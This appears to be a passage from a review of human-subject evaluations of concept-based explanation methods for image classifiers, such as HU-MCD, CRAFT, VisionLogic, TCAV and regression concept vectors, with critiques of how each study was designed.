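Automatically discovered concepts have no names, so people must recognise them from examples. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues try to make this easier with a method called HU-MCD. It builds on multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), which represents each concept as a group of directions. MCD works on the coarse grid of a layer's activations, so the regions it highlights often cut across objects.

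HU-MCD uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline objects and their parts in 400 pictures of a class. It then groups segments with similar activations and finds the few directions that best describe each group. ACE's grey padding can affect the network, so HU-MCD instead passes the outline through the network along with the picture. After the first layer, it discards activations that come only from outside the outline. As in MCD, the contributions add up to the logit.

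Grobrügge and colleagues tested concepts from three methods, HU-MCD, ACE and MCD, with 41 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five groups of examples from the same class the region belonged to. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, where guessing would give 20%. They also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, against 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. Participants did worst at matching with MCD because many of its concepts within a class looked alike. Everyone tried all three methods, so differences between people cannot explain the gap.

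How clear a method's concepts seem depends on the test. People almost always found the piece that didn't belong among ACE's image pieces, but matching a region to one of five similar groups is much harder. Neither task shows whether the network uses the concept. For example, one of HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog" consisted of human hands. Anyone can recognise them, but only an importance score can suggest whether they affect the prediction.

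Zhou and colleagues tested whether explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition seem reasonable to people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used a five-point scale to compare two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B". For each network and rival method, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons. On average, they preferred the Interpretable Basis Decomposition explanations to both single heatmaps and Network Dissection, which assigns concept names to individual channels, although some workers liked the simplicity of a single heatmap.

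In a second test, the two robots were different networks that had made the same prediction and used the same kind of explanation. Workers found ResNet-50's explanations more reasonable than those of three shallower networks, and about as reasonable as those of its own mirror image. Someone might use such a comparison to choose a model, so this test is closer to a real decision. But the concept detectors were also more accurate for ResNet-50 than for the others (0.80 against 0.63 for AlexNet, the weakest), so the workers may have noticed better labels rather than better reasoning. They could tell the networks apart about as well with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which have no labels.

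### Can people predict the network?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prediction test that Fel and colleagues later used for CRAFT. Participants see explanations for the pictures they study but not for the new ones, because an explanation can give away the answer. If a map were always green for "wolf" and red for "husky", participants could predict perfectly without learning how the network works.

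Each participant completed three rounds, studying five pictures and making predictions for seven in each. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations.

Colin and colleagues tested six pixel-based methods with 1,150 people. Three methods, including Grad-CAM, helped significantly with a network that used the background to tell wolves from huskies. Three methods also helped with images of leaves, but none helped with images of two species of fox. Methods that did well in pixel-deletion tests were no more useful to people than other methods, which is awkward because researchers often use such tests to promote new methods.

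Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. CRAFT did not help with the foxes either, although concept explanations should show what to look for.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method selects the few last-layer features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. For each feature, it then blurs parts of the picture until the activation no longer passes a threshold, and shows the part that made the difference. The table gives the utility scores. The "uninformative map" highlights visually striking areas without using the network.

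| Task | Uninformative map | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Husky or wolf | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Otter or beaver | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on the first two tasks, but Geng and colleagues report a significant gain over giving no explanation only for the first. Again, no method helped on the fox task.

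CRAFT scored 0.89 on the husky and wolf task in Geng and colleagues' study and 1.53 in its developers' own test. Geng and colleagues used different pictures and participants and ran CRAFT themselves, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. In each study, the researchers' own method ranked first on this task, so neither ranking is secure until an independent group repeats the comparison.

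### What if the explanation is visible during the test?

Schrouff and colleagues let participants see the explanations while they made their predictions. They recruited 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners and showed them 40 pictures, many of them hard cases such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. For each picture, participants guessed whether the network's top answer would be "zebra". One group saw no explanations, the second saw global concept scores for the zebra class, and the third saw both those scores and the Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) of each picture.

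The three groups were right 69%, 65% and 82% of the time, and members of the third group agreed with one another much more. Global scores alone did not help and may have slightly reduced accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task gave these scores little chance to help, because a statement about zebras in general is little help in understanding one odd picture.

The success of the local scores is hard to interpret because participants could have inferred the prediction from the chart without learning anything about how the network uses stripes. ICS attributes a change in the zebra probability to concepts, so the scores will tend to be near zero if the network assigns "zebra" almost no probability. They were zero for every concept in the picture of the zebra-donkey cross, which the network did not classify as a zebra. Some participants wondered whether scores of zero meant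 "not zebra".

The local scores also helped less when the network was wrong, which is when someone checking its work most needs help. On the 19 pictures that the network classified as most people did, accuracy was 84% with local scores and 66% without explanations. On the 11 that it got wrong, the figures were 74% and 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few pictures, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

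### Can people find a network's biases?

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared concept explanations with a very simple alternative. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks correlate with the class, so a network could use them as shortcuts.

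The researchers controlled the pictures, so they could change one property at a time and see what the network relied on. Changing the legs reversed 42% of its predictions, changing the colour reversed 7%, and changing the shape reversed 4%. Changing the background reversed almost 3%, but in no consistent direction.

The 240 participants had to say which properties mattered to the network. Some saw concepts found by a matrix factorisation similar to the one in ICE. Others saw counterfactuals, pictures altered so that the network's output changed. The rest saw only 50 ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. The sorted pictures worked better than the concepts. Counterfactuals worked about as well as the sorted pictures overall, and better for some properties.

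This was a hard test for concept explanations. The five concepts correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), and the position of the legs relative to the body is difficult to show by highlighting a region. But real classifiers may also depend on how parts are arranged. Sorted pictures are easy to produce, so a new explanation method should at least outperform them. In the studies by Colin and colleagues and Geng and colleagues, participants without explanations saw the network's predictions but no sorted pictures, so they may have been easier to beat.

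### A class score for an eye-disease classifier

Kim and colleagues used class-level scores to check a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe).

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" reports TCAV scores for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, using signs that doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so it may have been confusing the signs of the two grades. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight for grade 1.

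The concept score does not fully explain the mistake. It shows that moving the activations towards this sign raises the network's score for grade 1, but the mistake is that the network predicts grade 2 instead. Explaining that would require showing that the sign raises the score for grade 2 even more. Kim and colleagues also did not report changing the network as the doctor suggested, which would have shown whether she was right about the problem.

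### Measuring cell nuclei

Graziani and colleagues designed local and global explanations for a network that detects breast cancer in small patches of tissue with 92% accuracy. Their regression concept vectors represent measured properties of cell nuclei, such as size and texture, which pathologists already use to grade tumours. For a single patch, the doctor sees how sensitive the network's output is to each property and can judge whether the network flagged the patch for a medically sensible reason.

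For a whole class, they combine the sensitivities into a bidirectional relevance score:

*Br* = *R*² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² measures how well the concept vector predicts the property in new pictures, where 1 is a perfect prediction. It lowers the score of properties that the layer encodes poorly. The second factor is large when the sensitivities are similar from patch to patch, and its sign shows whether the property raises or lowers the output.

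Suppose *R*² is 0.6 and three patches have sensitivities of 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, so *Br* is 0.6 × 3 / 1 = 1.8. Sensitivities of −1, 3 and 7 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 4, so *Br* falls to 0.6 × 3 / 4 = 0.45.

The score measures how consistent a concept's influence is, not how large, so Graziani and colleagues are misleading when they write that it conveys magnitude. Sensitivities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 also give 1.8. If every patch has the same sensitivity, as happens for a logit at the layer just before it, the standard deviation is zero and the score becomes infinite. Graziani and colleagues also divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so one property always gets 1 or −1, however little it matters.

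| Property of the nuclei | TCAV score | *Br* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast in texture | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of texture | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The negative scores for uniformity and correlation mean that a more regular texture lowers the tumour score. This agrees with medical guidelines, which treat irregular nuclei as a warning sign. The *Br* for area is positive, so larger nuclei raise the tumour score on average, as a pathologist would expect. But according to the TCAV score, the effect is positive in only 34% of patches. These results can both be true if the positive effects are larger than the negative ones. A doctor who knew only the global *Br* could therefore misjudge what the network does with most patches.

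In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Graziani and colleagues calculated how each property affects the network's outputs for the wrong classes as well as the right one. The scores for the wrong classes (the off-diagonal scores) may be more useful to developers. For example, stretching a 3 vertically made the network more likely to read it as a 5, 7 or 9. A similar analysis could show which properties of a tissue sample push a network towards a particular misdiagnosis.

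### Do people make better decisions?

None of these experiments measured whether explanations lead to better decisions in practice. Graziani and colleagues leave testing their explanations in routine clinical work to future research, and the doctor in the eye-disease study commented on the scores but did not use them to diagnose patients. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of "robots" comes closest, but workers only judged which explanation was more reasonable.

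Better understanding may not be enough to change a decision. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A direct test in medicine would have doctors diagnose comparable cases with either the network's prediction alone or the prediction and an explanation. Researchers should count errors separately for cases where the network is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation that merely made doctors trust the network more would reduce errors in the first group and increase them in the second. With an accurate network, the overall result could still look like an improvement.
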